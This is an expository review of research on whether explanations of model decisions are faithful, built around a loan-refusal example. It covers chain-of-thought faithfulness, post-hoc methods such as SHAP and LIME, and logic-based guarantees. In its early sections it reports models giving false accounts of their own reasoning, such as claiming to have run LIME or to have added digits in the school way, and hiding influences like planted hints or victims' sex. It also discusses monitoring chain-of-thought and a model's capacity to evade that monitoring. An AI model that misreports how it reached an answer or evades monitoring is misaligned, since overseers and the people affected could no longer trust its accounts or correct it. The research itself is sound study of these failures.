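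Researchers can sometimes compare a model's account with its actual calculation. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, describe how Lindsey and colleagues traced Claude 3.5 Haiku's calculation as it added 36 and 59. The model combined ordinary addition with something like a lookup table for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, it said it had added the digits and carried the one, the method taught in school, and did not mention the lookup table.

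Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026), in *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, asked three models to rate how much each part of a record had influenced an answer, and then to describe the exact procedure behind the ratings. ChatGPT-5 usually replied that it had run LIME and gave the formula for the distance weights, but it had not run LIME, which requires scoring many altered versions of the record. In several replies it called its ratings "illustrative placeholders". Claude Sonnet 4.6 described a rule of thumb inspired by LIME and said it had not run the full method. Llama 3.1's description changed from one record to the next.

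### Reasons before the answer and reasons after it

The reasons a language model gives could have caused its answer only if it wrote them first. In chain-of-thought reasoning, a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and those steps become part of the text from which it produces the answer. This often improves the answer, so a lender who asks for reasons first may get a different decision from one who asks for them afterwards.

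The steps a model writes out can fail to explain its answer. Barez and colleagues give the example of a model asked for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm. It writes that the third side is 16 cm, then uses the correct length of 13 cm without comment and gets the right answer, 30 cm. Following the written steps would give 33 cm, so the model must have got the 13 from a calculation it didn't write down.

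Barez and colleagues set four conditions for treating a model's written reasoning as a faithful explanation. Changing a step should be able to change the answer. The answer should depend on the steps and not on something unstated. The steps should include every critical cause, though not every internal calculation. The fourth condition, that the reasoning be sound, is less strict because a model can reason badly and still report its reasoning accurately.

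Whether the written reasoning affects the answer seems to depend on the task. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews research suggesting that the reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the answer, but that models often continue writing reasoning long after their answer is fixed. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) tests whether errors inserted into the reasoning cause errors in what follows, and relates the results to the difficulty of the task. If this is right, the reasoning is most likely to have no effect on the answer in easy, routine cases, which presumably include many loan applications.

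### Planted hints

The best-known test of written reasoning adds something to the prompt that could change the model's answer, then looks for its influence in the reasoning. In the version in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), a model answers a multiple-choice question, then gets it again with an added sentence saying that a Stanford professor favours a different option. If the model switches to that option, the added sentence is very probably the reason, and the researchers check whether the written reasoning reflects this.

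Early tests found that language models' explanations left out things that had influenced their answers. Turpin and colleagues (2023, cited in Barez and colleagues) gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 prompts with example questions whose correct answer was always in the same position. The models often followed the pattern even when it led to a wrong answer, which cut their accuracy by as much as 36%. Their explanations never mentioned the pattern. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found that when a hint had swayed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

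More recent figures are better. *Lie to Me* (2026) covers 12 reasoning models and 10,276 answers that a hint had swayed. The reasoning mentioned the hint in 69.7% of them, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Some of the improvement may come from differences in measurement, since DeepSeek-R1 scores 74.8% here, nearly twice what Chen and colleagues found for the same model. Results also vary with the automated grader used to identify mentions. OLMo-3.1-32B-Think gets 81.0% from one and 71.9% from another.

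*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, and that mentioning it can be meaningless if it did not affect the reasoning. Barez and colleagues accept that hint tests can exaggerate unfaithfulness, but consider any notable rate of it dangerous. A good score is also weak evidence of faithfulness, because a model that reliably mentions a professor's opinion planted in the prompt might still leave out an applicant's postcode that affected its decision.

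Many researchers rely on models' written reasoning anyway. Barez and colleagues had GPT-4o classify 1,000 recent papers that use such reasoning. In 21.7%, a central claim depended on the reasoning being a true account of how the model works. Among the 35 medical papers, the share was 40%.

### Monitoring instead of faithfulness

In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI aim for written reasoning that is monitorable, meaning that a reader can use it to predict a property of the model's behaviour, such as whether it is cheating on a task. They regard full faithfulness as hard or impossible to measure, and as too strict a requirement. For example, a model that multiplies large numbers may not write that 2 × 2 = 4, which leaves its reasoning incomplete, but any reader can fill the gap.

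The evidence for monitoring a model's reasoning is fairly strong. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that reading this reasoning can catch misbehaviour far more effectively than watching only the model's actions and outputs, so the reasoning must have some connection to the model's behaviour. However, *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues) warns that monitorability may not survive changes in training or further scaling. In September 2026, The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quoted OpenAI as finding a "substantial decrease" in monitorability in GPT-6 Astra compared with earlier models. OpenAI adds that its evidence that Astra could evade monitoring comes largely from tests that told the model to do so, and that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions.

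Monitoring suits a developer who wants to catch bad behaviour across many tasks. It is less useful to a refused applicant, because it can work well without showing why the model refused her in particular.

### Deleting the cited evidence

When a model points to particular passages as its evidence, researchers can test whether its answer depends on them. They delete those passages and ask again, and then keep only those passages and ask again. If $f(x)$ is the model's prediction for a document $x$, and $r$ is the set of passages it cites, the two measures are averages over many documents:

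$$\mathrm{comp}(r)=\mathbb{E}_x\,|f(x)-f(x\setminus r)|, \qquad \mathrm{suff}(r)=\mathbb{E}_x\,|f(x)-f(r)|$$

If an explanation is faithful, deleting the evidence it cites should change the prediction a lot, and keeping only that evidence should change it little. The loan example shows why both tests are necessary. Suppose an explanation of the refusal cites only the applicant's low income. Deleting that fact leaves her short tenure and lowers her score from 0.9 to 0.2, so the explanation does very well on the first test. But keeping only her low income also lowers the score, to 0.3, so the explanation left something out.

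*SAE-Audit* (Shen, 2026) applied both tests to predictions of whether a clinical trial would finish or stop early. Two language models read 250 trial protocols, which set out each trial's design, and supported each prediction with up to five verbatim quotations from the protocol. For deepseek-v4-flash, deleting the cited passages changed the predicted probability 1.4 times as much as deleting the same number of random passages of the same length. For GPT-5.6-terra, the ratio was 1.2. A ratio of 1 would mean that the cited passages affected the prediction no more than random ones. For 37% of the protocols, deepseek-v4-flash gave exactly the same probability without any of the passages it had cited.

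Shen also built a predictor that adds up weights for named clinical concepts in the protocol, so its explanation comes straight from its calculation. Its ratio was 2.6. On a second task, estimating how many participants a trial would have, all three ratios were between 1.8 and 1.9, so the language models' citations were as good as the predictor's. The language models' weak results on the first task may partly reflect weak predictions. They were only 61% and 63% accurate, where guessing would give 50%, and a model that can barely do a task may have no consistent reasons for its answers.

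Deletion can also make a faithful explanation look unfaithful. If an applicant's file mentions the same missed payments in two passages and the model cites one, deleting that passage may not change the answer, because the other is still there. Some of the 37% could be cases like this.

Shen's simplest check is whether the language models' quotations appear in the protocol, which requires no access to the models. Between 16% and 19% did not, even allowing for small differences in wording. An applicant could check the quotations in a refusal letter against her own file in the same way. A missing quotation would give her something definite to dispute, but she still wouldn't know whether a quotation that does appear in her file affected the decision.

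Teofili and colleagues compared self-explanations with conventional post-hoc methods on entity resolution, which means deciding whether two records describe the same thing, such as the same camera in two shops' catalogues. Lenders do this when they match an applicant to a credit file, and a mistake could give her someone else's defaults. Using three language models and ten data sets, the researchers removed the fields that each explanation ranked highest and measured how quickly the model's matching got worse, on a score where lower is better. Self-explanations that rated whole fields scored between 0.15 and 0.32, while the post-hoc methods scored below 0.1. The models also proposed changes that would supposedly reverse their own answers. These worked in 63% to 81% of cases, compared with 82% to 100% for the post-hoc methods.

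Part of that advantage is built in. CERTA, one of the post-hoc methods, finds its counterfactuals by altering the records and querying the model until the answer changes, so they still work when someone tries them again. The language model generated its counterfactuals without testing them. But this testing is also a good reason to prefer the post-hoc method, if the lender can afford the extra queries, which are expensive. Teofili and colleagues found that using self-explanations to decide which fields to alter first gave results nearly as good at a fraction of the cost.

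In the same study, Claude Sonnet 4.6's ratings were much less faithful when its answer was wrong, although including worked examples in the prompt removed most of the gap. The post-hoc methods were almost equally faithful for right and wrong answers. The gap in the model's ratings is more worrying for accountability, because people mostly contest decisions they believe are wrong and need faithful explanations of them.

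### Predicting the model's other answers

If an explanation reveals how a model decides, it should help someone predict what the model will do in similar cases. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, built a test on this idea, partly because stronger models fall for planted hints less often, which leaves hint tests with little to measure. In one of their tasks, a language model reads a description of a patient, judges whether the patient has heart disease, and explains its answer. A second model then predicts what the first would answer for another patient who differs in one or two respects. It does so once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

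$$\mathrm{NSG}=\frac{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{with}}-\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1-\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

If the predictor is right 70% of the time without explanations and 79% with them, the score is 0.09/0.30, or 30%.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases from seven data sets, including medical records, incomes and moral dilemmas, with five models as predictors. Every model's explanations helped on average, with scores from 11% to 37%. This is the best evidence that self-explanations carry information about how a model decides. But scores ranged from 6% on moral dilemmas to 43% on diabetes.

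After reading the explanation, all five predictors were wrong in about 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model. Mayne and colleagues call these explanations highly misleading. In one dilemma, a car could continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, on the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve into the men. The stated principle was respectable, and a reader who saw only the first answer would have had no reason to suspect that the victims' sex had mattered. This pattern of hidden bias does not seem to be general. When the task was to predict a person's income, changing the person's sex, race or age did not make misleading explanations more likely, but changing their education or occupation did.

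An explanation might also help a predictor just because it is sensible, whoever wrote it. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each self-explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. Self-explanations still did better, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For the GPT-5 models, the score was 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with the substitutes. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. It could well be, but roughly nine-tenths of the benefit came from reasons that another competent model could have supplied without access to the decision.

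Scores may also be unreliable because of how the predictors work. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) found in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* that language models acting as predictors often seem to solve the original task themselves and make little use of the explanation. Predictors did equally well with an explanation that linked the label "dentist" to words such as "dentistry" and "teeth" and with one that listed only words that counted against the label, such as "professor" and "faculty". When the labels were hidden, explanations could score well just by giving them away. Mayne and colleagues reduce the problem of predictors solving the task themselves by subtracting what they achieve without an explanation, but a low score may still mean that the predictor ignored a good explanation.

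Researchers with access to a model can test what causes its answers instead of relying on its explanations. For *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for odd behaviour in responses to real users' prompts, then edited the prompts to find the causes. Gemma 3, for instance, misdescribed a function for generating random numbers in 26 of 30 attempts. When they renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it did so in only 1 of 30, so the names had caused the error. Training models on the results of many such experiments made them better at predicting whether an edit would change their own behaviour, but training them to explain the behaviour in words gave mixed results. Karvonen and colleagues also point to a method by Hase and Potts that gained 35 percentage points in tests with planted hints but only 2 on ordinary benchmark questions.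 Success in hint tests may therefore be a poor guide to performance in everyday use.

Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that their score is an average, so a lender could use it to choose between two models but not to confirm the explanation a model gives for its decision on one applicant.

### True reasons that leave the applicant refused

Language models also explain decisions that other programs make. This isn't strictly self-explanation, but it allows a cleaner test because the real reasons are known. Pan, Meng and Suk (2026), in *Distilling Black-Box Machine Learning into a Small, Self-Explaining Language Model*, trained a small language model to put a statistical model's estimates and attributions into words, and checked every text against the numbers. In their study of high-school students, 98.8% of the texts passed. They also found that the writing was equally fluent when the underlying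 estimates were poor. They cite an audit of credit-scoring documents in which language models had reversed whether some factors counted for or against an applicant.

An explanation can be accurate and still be useless to the person who receives it. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) describes a family that applies for public housing in the United States. Its assets are above the limit and it owns a suitable home, either of which alone rules it out. A language model given the rules and the application correctly explains that the assets are too high. The family reduces its assets, applies again, and is refused because of the home. The family has to fix both problems, whereas the applicant in the loan example could fix either her income or her tenure because her refusal depended on the combination.

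Arunkumar collected 141,750 explanations from 20 language models for decisions under seven sets of rules, covering computer access, food assistance, student aid and public housing. For each one, he calculated whether changing the facts it cited could reverse the refusal. This is possible only if the explanation cites something from every reason that would be enough for a refusal by itself. When a refusal had several such reasons, 37% of the explanations that stated at least one of them completely would still have left the person refused, whichever of the cited facts changed. The best commercial models cited enough facts to reverse 92% to 99% of refusals with several reasons, and the smallest open models 23% to 70%. With four or more independent reasons, even the commercial models averaged 84%.

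Checking whether the stated reasons are true does not catch this failure. Arunkumar asked other language models to judge the explanations, and they rated 84% to 89% of them as correct or nearly so, hardly distinguishing those that would help from those that would not. When he asked instead whether acting on the explanation would work, the strongest judge could almost always tell the helpful explanations from the unhelpful ones.

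Asking for every applicable rule improved the results of all the open models that had much room to improve. Asking what the person should change did not help the three smaller models he tested. When he applied their advice exactly as written, it reversed the refusal in only 17% to 21% of cases. The explanations also depended heavily on access to the rules. Gemma 4 31B, the strongest open model, gave usable explanations for 97% of refusals when given the rules and for 58% without them.

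## How much an explanation reveals about the model

A refused loan applicant who doubts her explanation could compare it with one given to someone with an almost identical file, or ask the lender to run a second explanation method on her own file. Researchers have made both comparisons and often found large differences. Later mathematical work suggests that unreliable software is not the whole problem. If a model can be arbitrarily complicated, most post-hoc explanations are compatible with almost any behaviour on other inputs.

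### Similar cases and repeated runs

In *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) measured how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. They searched near a given input for the largest ratio of change in the attributions to change in the input. LIME and SHAP explanations were stable on a simple linear classifier but varied considerably between neighbouring points on a small neural network. In another test, they altered a photograph of a bull mastiff so slightly that a person could hardly see the change. The classifier's probability for the breed fell only from 0.7308 to 0.7307, but the map of important pixels looked very different.

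These cases came from a search for the worst ones, so they don't show how often an ordinary applicant would run into the problem. An unstable explanation may also be correct, because the model may be responding to noise. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola think a developer hunting for bugs would want to see that noise in the explanation, but someone trying to understand the thing being predicted would not.

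In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) studied a model that predicted from US census records whether people earned more than 50,000 dollars. Without retraining the model, Patel replaced each person's exact age with the midpoint of an age band, as data engineers often do. At most 5.8% of the predictions changed. But between 45% and 94% of people, depending on the bands, kept the same prediction while their SHAP value for age shifted by more than 95% of the shifts caused by rerunning SHAP. Some shift is legitimate, since the model now receives a different age. The order of the features hardly changed, so a letter listing the top three reasons would usually have stayed the same. LIME was 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent between runs than SHAP, and in four of the six banding schemes its randomness was as large as the effect of the bands.

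SHAP's rankings can change from one run to the next. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* gives the example of Alice, whom a credit model refuses with high confidence. The first run of SHAP ranks the credit amount, her existing credit lines and the loan's duration highest. A second run, on the same model and the same file, replaces all three with her savings, her checking account and her credit history. Condensing the reference records into a few clusters makes SHAP more repeatable, but the results can then differ sharply from those from the full set, so a lender can't take repeatability as a sign of accuracy.

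### Different methods and different models

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods. Of these, 22 almost always ran several on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. One recalled a loan refusal where bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

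The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME, SHAP and four based on gradients. On a neural network that predicted COMPAS risk levels from seven features, 10 of the 15 possible pairs of methods produced negatively correlated feature rankings for multiple defendants. Disagreement was stronger on German loan data with 20 features, and stronger still on news text. But LIME and SHAP agreed closely on images when both divided them into the same patches. When the researchers showed data scientists conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on, in 86% of answers the data scientists either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said they didn't know.

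The same problem appears in a more recent credit-risk study, *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026). LIME and SHAP share eight of their top ten features for the study's model, but LIME ranks home ownership first and SHAP ranks it eleventh. The system passes the top four features to a language model that writes the explanation, so home ownership could come first in a letter based on LIME and be missing from one based on SHAP.

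Sarpong and Commey object that methods often disagree because they calculate different quantities. They would first check that both methods explain the same output, divide the input into the same features and treat missing features the same way, and would treat a disagreement as meaningful only if all three match. The objection is sound. In the loan example, the gradient gives income a larger number than tenure, while SHAP gives income zero if the reference is someone else with a low income, and neither result is a mistake. This should reassure a developer who knows which quantity each method computes, but it does little for an applicant whose letter just lists "main reasons".

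Explanations can also differ because the models differ. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compared SHAP rankings between models that made the same predictions. Across 93,510 comparisons on 24 data sets, the rank correlation was below 0.5 in 35.4% of cases. Models of the same type mostly agreed, while models of different types, such as decision trees and linear models, disagreed more. A linear model has to divide the joint effect of several features into a separate effect for each. Each explanation may be faithful to its own model, but a lender's choice between two equally accurate models also determines the reasons its applicants are given.

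### What an explanation rules out

Günther and colleagues ask what someone can learn about a model from an explanation, even if the method has computed it without error. Their test has four steps:

1. Take the set $\mathcal{F}$ of all functions that the model could be, given what the recipient already knows. She might know, for example, that it is a decision tree.
2. Keep the functions that give this applicant the score she received. Call this set $\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}$.
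3. Of those, keep the functions for which the method would also produce the explanation she received. Call this set $\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}$.
4. Compare the complexity of the two sets. The explanation is informative if the second is strictly less complex than the first.

Counting functions wouldn't work for the last step, because both sets are usually infinite. Günther and colleagues use Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a set of functions can match pure noise. Draw $n$ applicants at random and flip a coin for each, recording heads as $+1$ and tails as $-1$. Then look through the set for the function whose scores best match the coins, and average the quality of the match over many repetitions:

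$$R_n(\mathcal{F})=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sup_{f\in\mathcal{F}}\frac{\sigma_1 f(x_1)+\dots+\sigma_n f(x_n)}{n}\Big]$$

Here $\sigma_i$ is the coin flip for applicant $x_i$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the repetitions. A set with only one function has complexity zero, since a fixed function matches coin flips no better than chance. If scores run from −1 to 1 and the set can match every pattern of coin flips, its complexity is 1. So an explanation is uninformative about how the model treats other applicants when the functions consistent with it can fit random decisions about them as well as the functions that were possible before the explanation.

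An explanation can rule out some models and still reveal too little about the one in use. A decision tree's score is flat except where it jumps, so its slope is zero almost everywhere. An applicant who learns that the slope at her file is zero can exclude only the trees that jump at exactly that point, and the remaining trees vary just as widely. An explanation that just repeats the score is even less informative because it rules out nothing new, even though it is perfectly faithful.

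Two simple functions show how much a slope can hide. Suppose two lenders refuse anyone who scores 0.5 or above, and both give an applicant 0.6. Let $t$ be additional income in thousands of pounds. The models are

$$f(t)=0.6-0.02t, \qquad g(t)=0.6-0.02t+0.01t^2.$$

At her present income, $t=0$, the two models have the same score and slope, so both lenders would send her the same gradient explanation, that more income lowers the score by 0.02 per thousand pounds. If she earns 6,000 pounds more, the first model scores her at 0.48 and approves the loan. The second scores her at 0.84, because its score stops falling after the first thousand pounds and then climbs.

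The slope can be misleading even if the model is almost a straight line. Adding a tiny ripple, $0.001\sin(100t)$, to the first model changes no score by more than 0.001, but the slope at her income becomes $+0.08$, which would suggest that earning more increases her risk. Günther and colleagues prove that gradients are uninformative for the whole class of straight lines with small ripples.

There are similar results for other methods, including anchors presented with their precision. An anchor is a rule such as "income below 20,000 pounds and less than a year in the job". Its precision is the share of the cases it covers that get the same decision as the applicant.

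| Explanation | Uninformative if the model may be | Informative if |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | any differentiable function | the slope is limited and changes at a limited rate |
| SHAP | a decision tree of any depth | the tree has limited depth |
| Anchor | a decision tree of any depth, and the rule has exceptions | the tree has limited depth, or the rule has no exceptions |
| Counterfactual | a decision tree of any depth, or any continuous function | the tree has limited depth, or no closer profile gets a different decision |

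The result for SHAP is the most surprising, because SHAP queries the model over a much wider region than a gradient does. An applicant's SHAP values depend only on the model's average score and on its scores for profiles that share at least one exact value with hers. A deep enough tree can isolate those profiles in tiny regions and give all other profiles any scores, as long as the model's average score stays at the required value.

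If a counterfactual is guaranteed to be the closest profile that would get a different decision, it shows that the model rejects every profile closer to the applicant's. In practice, programs search nearby profiles only until they find one that is approved, so they don't provide this guarantee. An applicant told that she would have got the loan at 45,000 pounds therefore learns the model's decision at that figure but, if the model can be any continuous function, nothing about its decision at 46,000.

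### How much the result matters for one decision

This standard is demanding. Günther and colleagues show that SHAP can fail it even for a model that simply adds up a separate effect for each feature. SHAP recovers those effects correctly, but it is still uninformative if each effect can be a tree of any depth. The applicant may correctly learn that her income of 21,300 pounds added 0.3 to her score relative to the average. She may still have no idea what an income of 21,400 pounds would have done, but it seems odd to say that she has learned nothing.

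Günther and colleagues anticipate the objection that a local explanation should only give the rationale for one decision. They reply that the methods probe the model at other points, so an explanation and the model's behaviour at those points constrain each other. They also think it is hard or impossible to judge a method by looking at its explanations in isolation. A more practical reply is that an applicant whose income is recorded incorrectly needs to know what her score would have been with the correct figure, which depends on how the model behaves at a different point.

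Deployed models are more restricted than arbitrary differentiable functions. A lender's trees, for example, have some maximum depth. The lender knows this limit, but the applicant doesn't unless the lender tells her and somebody verifies it. In practice, the theorems mean that an explanation needs to come with a verified statement about the model. Günther and colleagues stress that this applies to honest providers too, and they doubt that current methods suit the EU's AI Act without such additions.

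A lender could instead certify that the explanation changes only slowly within a stated distance of the applicant's file. The lender would then be guaranteeing stability as Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola measure it. For models whose slopes are limited, this guarantee is enough to make gradient explanations informative.

The usefulness of such a promise depends on how tight the limit is. If the lender in the example could certify that the slope changes by no more than 0.001 for each thousand pounds, the applicant's score with 6,000 pounds more would lie between 0.462 and 0.498, and she could count on approval. If the limit were 0.02, which is the rate at which the slope of $g$ changes, her score could be anywhere from 0.12 to 0.84. Both explanations are informative by the definition, but only the first would help her. Günther and colleagues leave open how to measure the amount of information in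 an explanation and how much people need.

### Questions that attributions fail to answer

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) starts from the questions people bring to an explanation, such as whether a higher income would lower the applicant's score or whether the model responds to a feature at all. Its theorem covers methods with two properties. The first is that the attributions add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the average score of the reference group. The second is that when the model is a sum of separate feature effects, each feature's attribution depends only on its own effect. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

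Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for such a method, any attribution to a feature is compatible with any response of the model to changes in that feature near the applicant. This holds as long as the feature can take more than a few values and the class of possible models is moderately rich, as it is for most neural networks. A model whose only input is income shows why. Income's SHAP value is the applicant's score minus the average score. If she scores 0.6 and the average is 0.4, income gets 0.2, whether a raise would lower her score, increase it or leave it unchanged.

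Therefore, no way of interpreting the attributions can beat guessing across all these models. A rule that correctly identifies 70% of the models in which income matters can guarantee correctly identifying only 30% of those in which it doesn't, which is no better than flipping a weighted coin. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values close to zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the survival results. Their theorem implies that this inference is unreliable.

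The theorem covers the worst case, so they also ran experiments to see whether ordinary models behave this badly. They trained ten neural networks on each of eight data sets, five of tables and three of images. They then tested whether attributions could predict the effect of raising or lowering a feature and whether the model was sensitive to that feature. SHAP and integrated gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tables, but no method did well on the images. The networks were small and the tests used only 20 cases per data set, but nobody had built the networks to make the methods fail, so the results are harder to dismiss than the theorem alone.

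The success of gradients fits with what Günther and colleagues found. A gradient correctly describes a small enough change, which for the second model above means a change of up to about a thousand pounds. The applicant can't tell from the gradient where that limit is.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend choosing a question about the model and answering it by querying the model directly many times. In one of their calculations, a model has ten features and its output can't change faster than a known rate. Roughly 20,000 queries are then enough to detect, more than 90% of the time and with no false alarms, that a 5% change in the features moves the output by more than 1%. A bank or a regulator with access could easily run that many queries on a model that uses tabular data, but an applicant can't run any. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features.

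### Explanations with a guarantee

Logic-based methods take a different route and prove something about the model. An abductive explanation is a set of the applicant's inputs that guarantees the decision whatever the values of her other inputs, and from which nothing can be dropped. If the model $M$ gives the decision $c$ to an applicant with values $v_1,\dots,v_n$, the set $S$ must satisfy

$$\forall x:\ \Big(\bigwedge_{i\in S} x_i=v_i\Big)\rightarrow M(x)=c,$$

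and no smaller part of $S$ may do so. In the loan example, $S$ contains both low income and short tenure. Low income alone doesn't guarantee a refusal, because the lender approves people with low income and longer tenure, and short tenure alone doesn't guarantee one either. The method needs no reference group and doesn't have to split the joint effect between the two features.

*Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (2026) finds such a set for a neural network by starting with every input fixed and freeing them one by one. Each time, a solver looks for values of the free inputs that would change the decision. If it finds any, the input just freed goes back into the set; otherwise it stays free. Freeing our applicant's income allows an approval, so income goes back, and the same happens with tenure. The set never includes an input that the model ignores, whereas some versions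 of SHAP give credit to unused inputs that are correlated with used ones.

The guarantee also gives people a specific claim to dispute. If the same model approved one applicant with both low income and short tenure, the lender's explanation would be wrong.

Günther and colleagues' results partly support this approach. An abductive explanation works like an anchor without exceptions, which is informative even for trees of any depth. But their proof requires the rule to cover a substantial share of the population. "Low income" meets that requirement, but "an income of exactly 21,340 pounds" covers practically nobody, so a set that fixes exact amounts may reveal very little. *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (2025) offers one solution by using inequalities, which can also relate one input to another. A lender could then guarantee a refusal for every income below some amount.

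One decision can have several abductive explanations. An applicant whose income is not low and whose tenure is not short has two, because either fact alone guarantees approval. The order in which the procedure removes inputs determines which one she receives. This can harm people who are refused. In Arunkumar's housing example, the family's assets and its home are each enough for refusal, so a correct proof could cite only the assets, and the family would still be refused even if it fixed that problem.

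*On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2022) also computes contrastive explanations, which are minimal sets of inputs whose change could alter the decision. The family has one such set, containing both the assets and the home. Our loan applicant has two sets of one input each, income and tenure, which match her two counterfactuals. Every contrastive set shares at least one input with every abductive set, so a program that has all the sets of one kind can compute all the sets of the other. Contrastive sets are more useful to a refused person who wants to know what to fix.

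### What the guarantee costs

For a single decision tree, the guarantee takes little computation. Izza and colleagues give algorithms whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the tree and was negligible in their experiments. The obvious way to explain a tree's decision is to list the conditions on the path it followed, but they found that almost every tree has some paths with unnecessary conditions. Suppose a tree approves anyone with high income and checks tenure only when income is low. An applicant with low income and long tenure is approved along the path "low income, tenure not short". Her tenure alone guarantees the approval, but a reader of the path might think that her low income helped. The path is still an accurate record of the tree's steps, so whether she should get the full path or only the sufficient condition depends on whether she wants to check those steps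 or know what was enough for approval.

Neural networks are much harder, because each query to the solver requires a proof about every possible value of the free inputs. In *Binary Spiking Neural Networks as Causal Models* (2026), explanations for a simplified type of network took hours with one kind of solver but significantly less time with one that works directly with whole numbers. *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* compares its method, which needs one query per explanation, with an established tool that needs one for every input. Its scaling test used handwritten-digit images of 100 to 2,500 pixels and a network with two hidden layers of 50 units, a size chosen to limit timeouts.

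Logical explanations can now be computed for larger networks. *FAME* (2026) presents the first abductive explanations of their kind for a ResNet, a deep image-recognition network, on a standard set of small photographs where exact methods become intractable. It calculates approximate bounds on the network's behavior. The resulting set of inputs still guarantees the decision but may include some that aren't needed, and *FAME* provides a way to measure how far the set could be from minimal. *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) extends logical explanations to any network without loops and reports tests on handwritten digits and traffic signs.

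Another option is to choose a model that is easier to prove things about. A neural additive model adds up the outputs of many small networks, each of which takes only one input. According to *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026), the number of queries for such a model grows only with the logarithm of the number of inputs, and each query takes little computation because it concerns one small network. The paper also states that this kind of verification does not yet scale to state-of-the-art models. A lender that scores applicants on a few dozen inputs with a tree or a small network could probably provide guaranteed explanations today, but one that uses a large language model could not.

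## Whether an approximate explanation is good enough for the people who use it

Most post-hoc explanations approximate the model without a guarantee of how closely they match it. Some critics conclude that high-stakes decisions should not rely on them. Defenders reply that an approximation can still help a doctor or a loan officer make better decisions. Researchers have tested this claim in experiments.

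### Rudin's argument against explaining black boxes

Rudin argues that if an explanation matched everything a black box computes, it would be an equivalent model that people could understand, so the lender could use it instead of the black box. If the explanation does not match everything, it is wrong somewhere, and people cannot trust it or the model it is meant to explain. Rudin concludes that high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models. In a later statement to the US Senate, Rudin wrote that explanations of black boxes should not be used and called LIME and SHAP untrustworthy.

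The claim that a perfect explanation would replace the model holds for global surrogates, which are meant to reproduce the model. It is less convincing for a limited statement about one decision, which can be correct but incomplete. In the loan example, "you would have been approved if your income had not been low" is exactly true of the lender's model, but nobody could use it to score other applicants.

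Rudin separately objects that incomplete explanations can leave out so much that they explain nothing. In one of her examples, an image classifier is given a photograph of a dog, and the heat map of the pixels that count towards "Siberian husky" looks essentially the same as the map for "transverse flute". Each map shows which parts of the photograph the network uses, but not how it uses them.

The other half of the dilemma concerns explanations that match the model only most of the time. A lender can check whether a surrogate and the black box agree on a particular applicant by running both, but even when they agree, the surrogate's reasons may still be wrong. In the loan example, LIME's equal-weight surrogate reproduces all four decisions but gets every score wrong.

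Mistaking an approximate model for the original led the news organisation ProPublica to accuse COMPAS, a risk tool used in American courts, of depending on race even after allowing for age and criminal history. ProPublica had fitted a simple model to COMPAS's scores, and that model used race. Rudin thinks it entirely possible that COMPAS depends on race only through its correlation with those two factors. She would call such models "summaries of predictions" so that nobody mistakes them for the tool's own calculation.

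The argument is weakest where it moves from distrusting the explanation to distrusting the model. A hospital can measure how often a model is right without being able to explain it. Babic and colleagues compare this with paracetamol, which doctors trust although nobody fully understands how it relieves pain. Clinical trials and the institutions that run them justify that trust. Good test results can likewise justify using a model, although they do not show that it was right about a particular applicant.

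Rudin's conclusion also depends on the interpretable model being accurate enough. Besides the evidence from credit and criminal justice, she describes a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, where the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed data set. Interpreting the results helped the team more, because it revealed errors in the data and false assumptions about how the data were generated. She has not yet found a high-stakes application that needs a black box. Babic and Cohen (2023) disagree in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*. They expect that choosing an interpretable model will sometimes mean accepting a less accurate one, including in some medical cases, and would rather people faced that choice openly.

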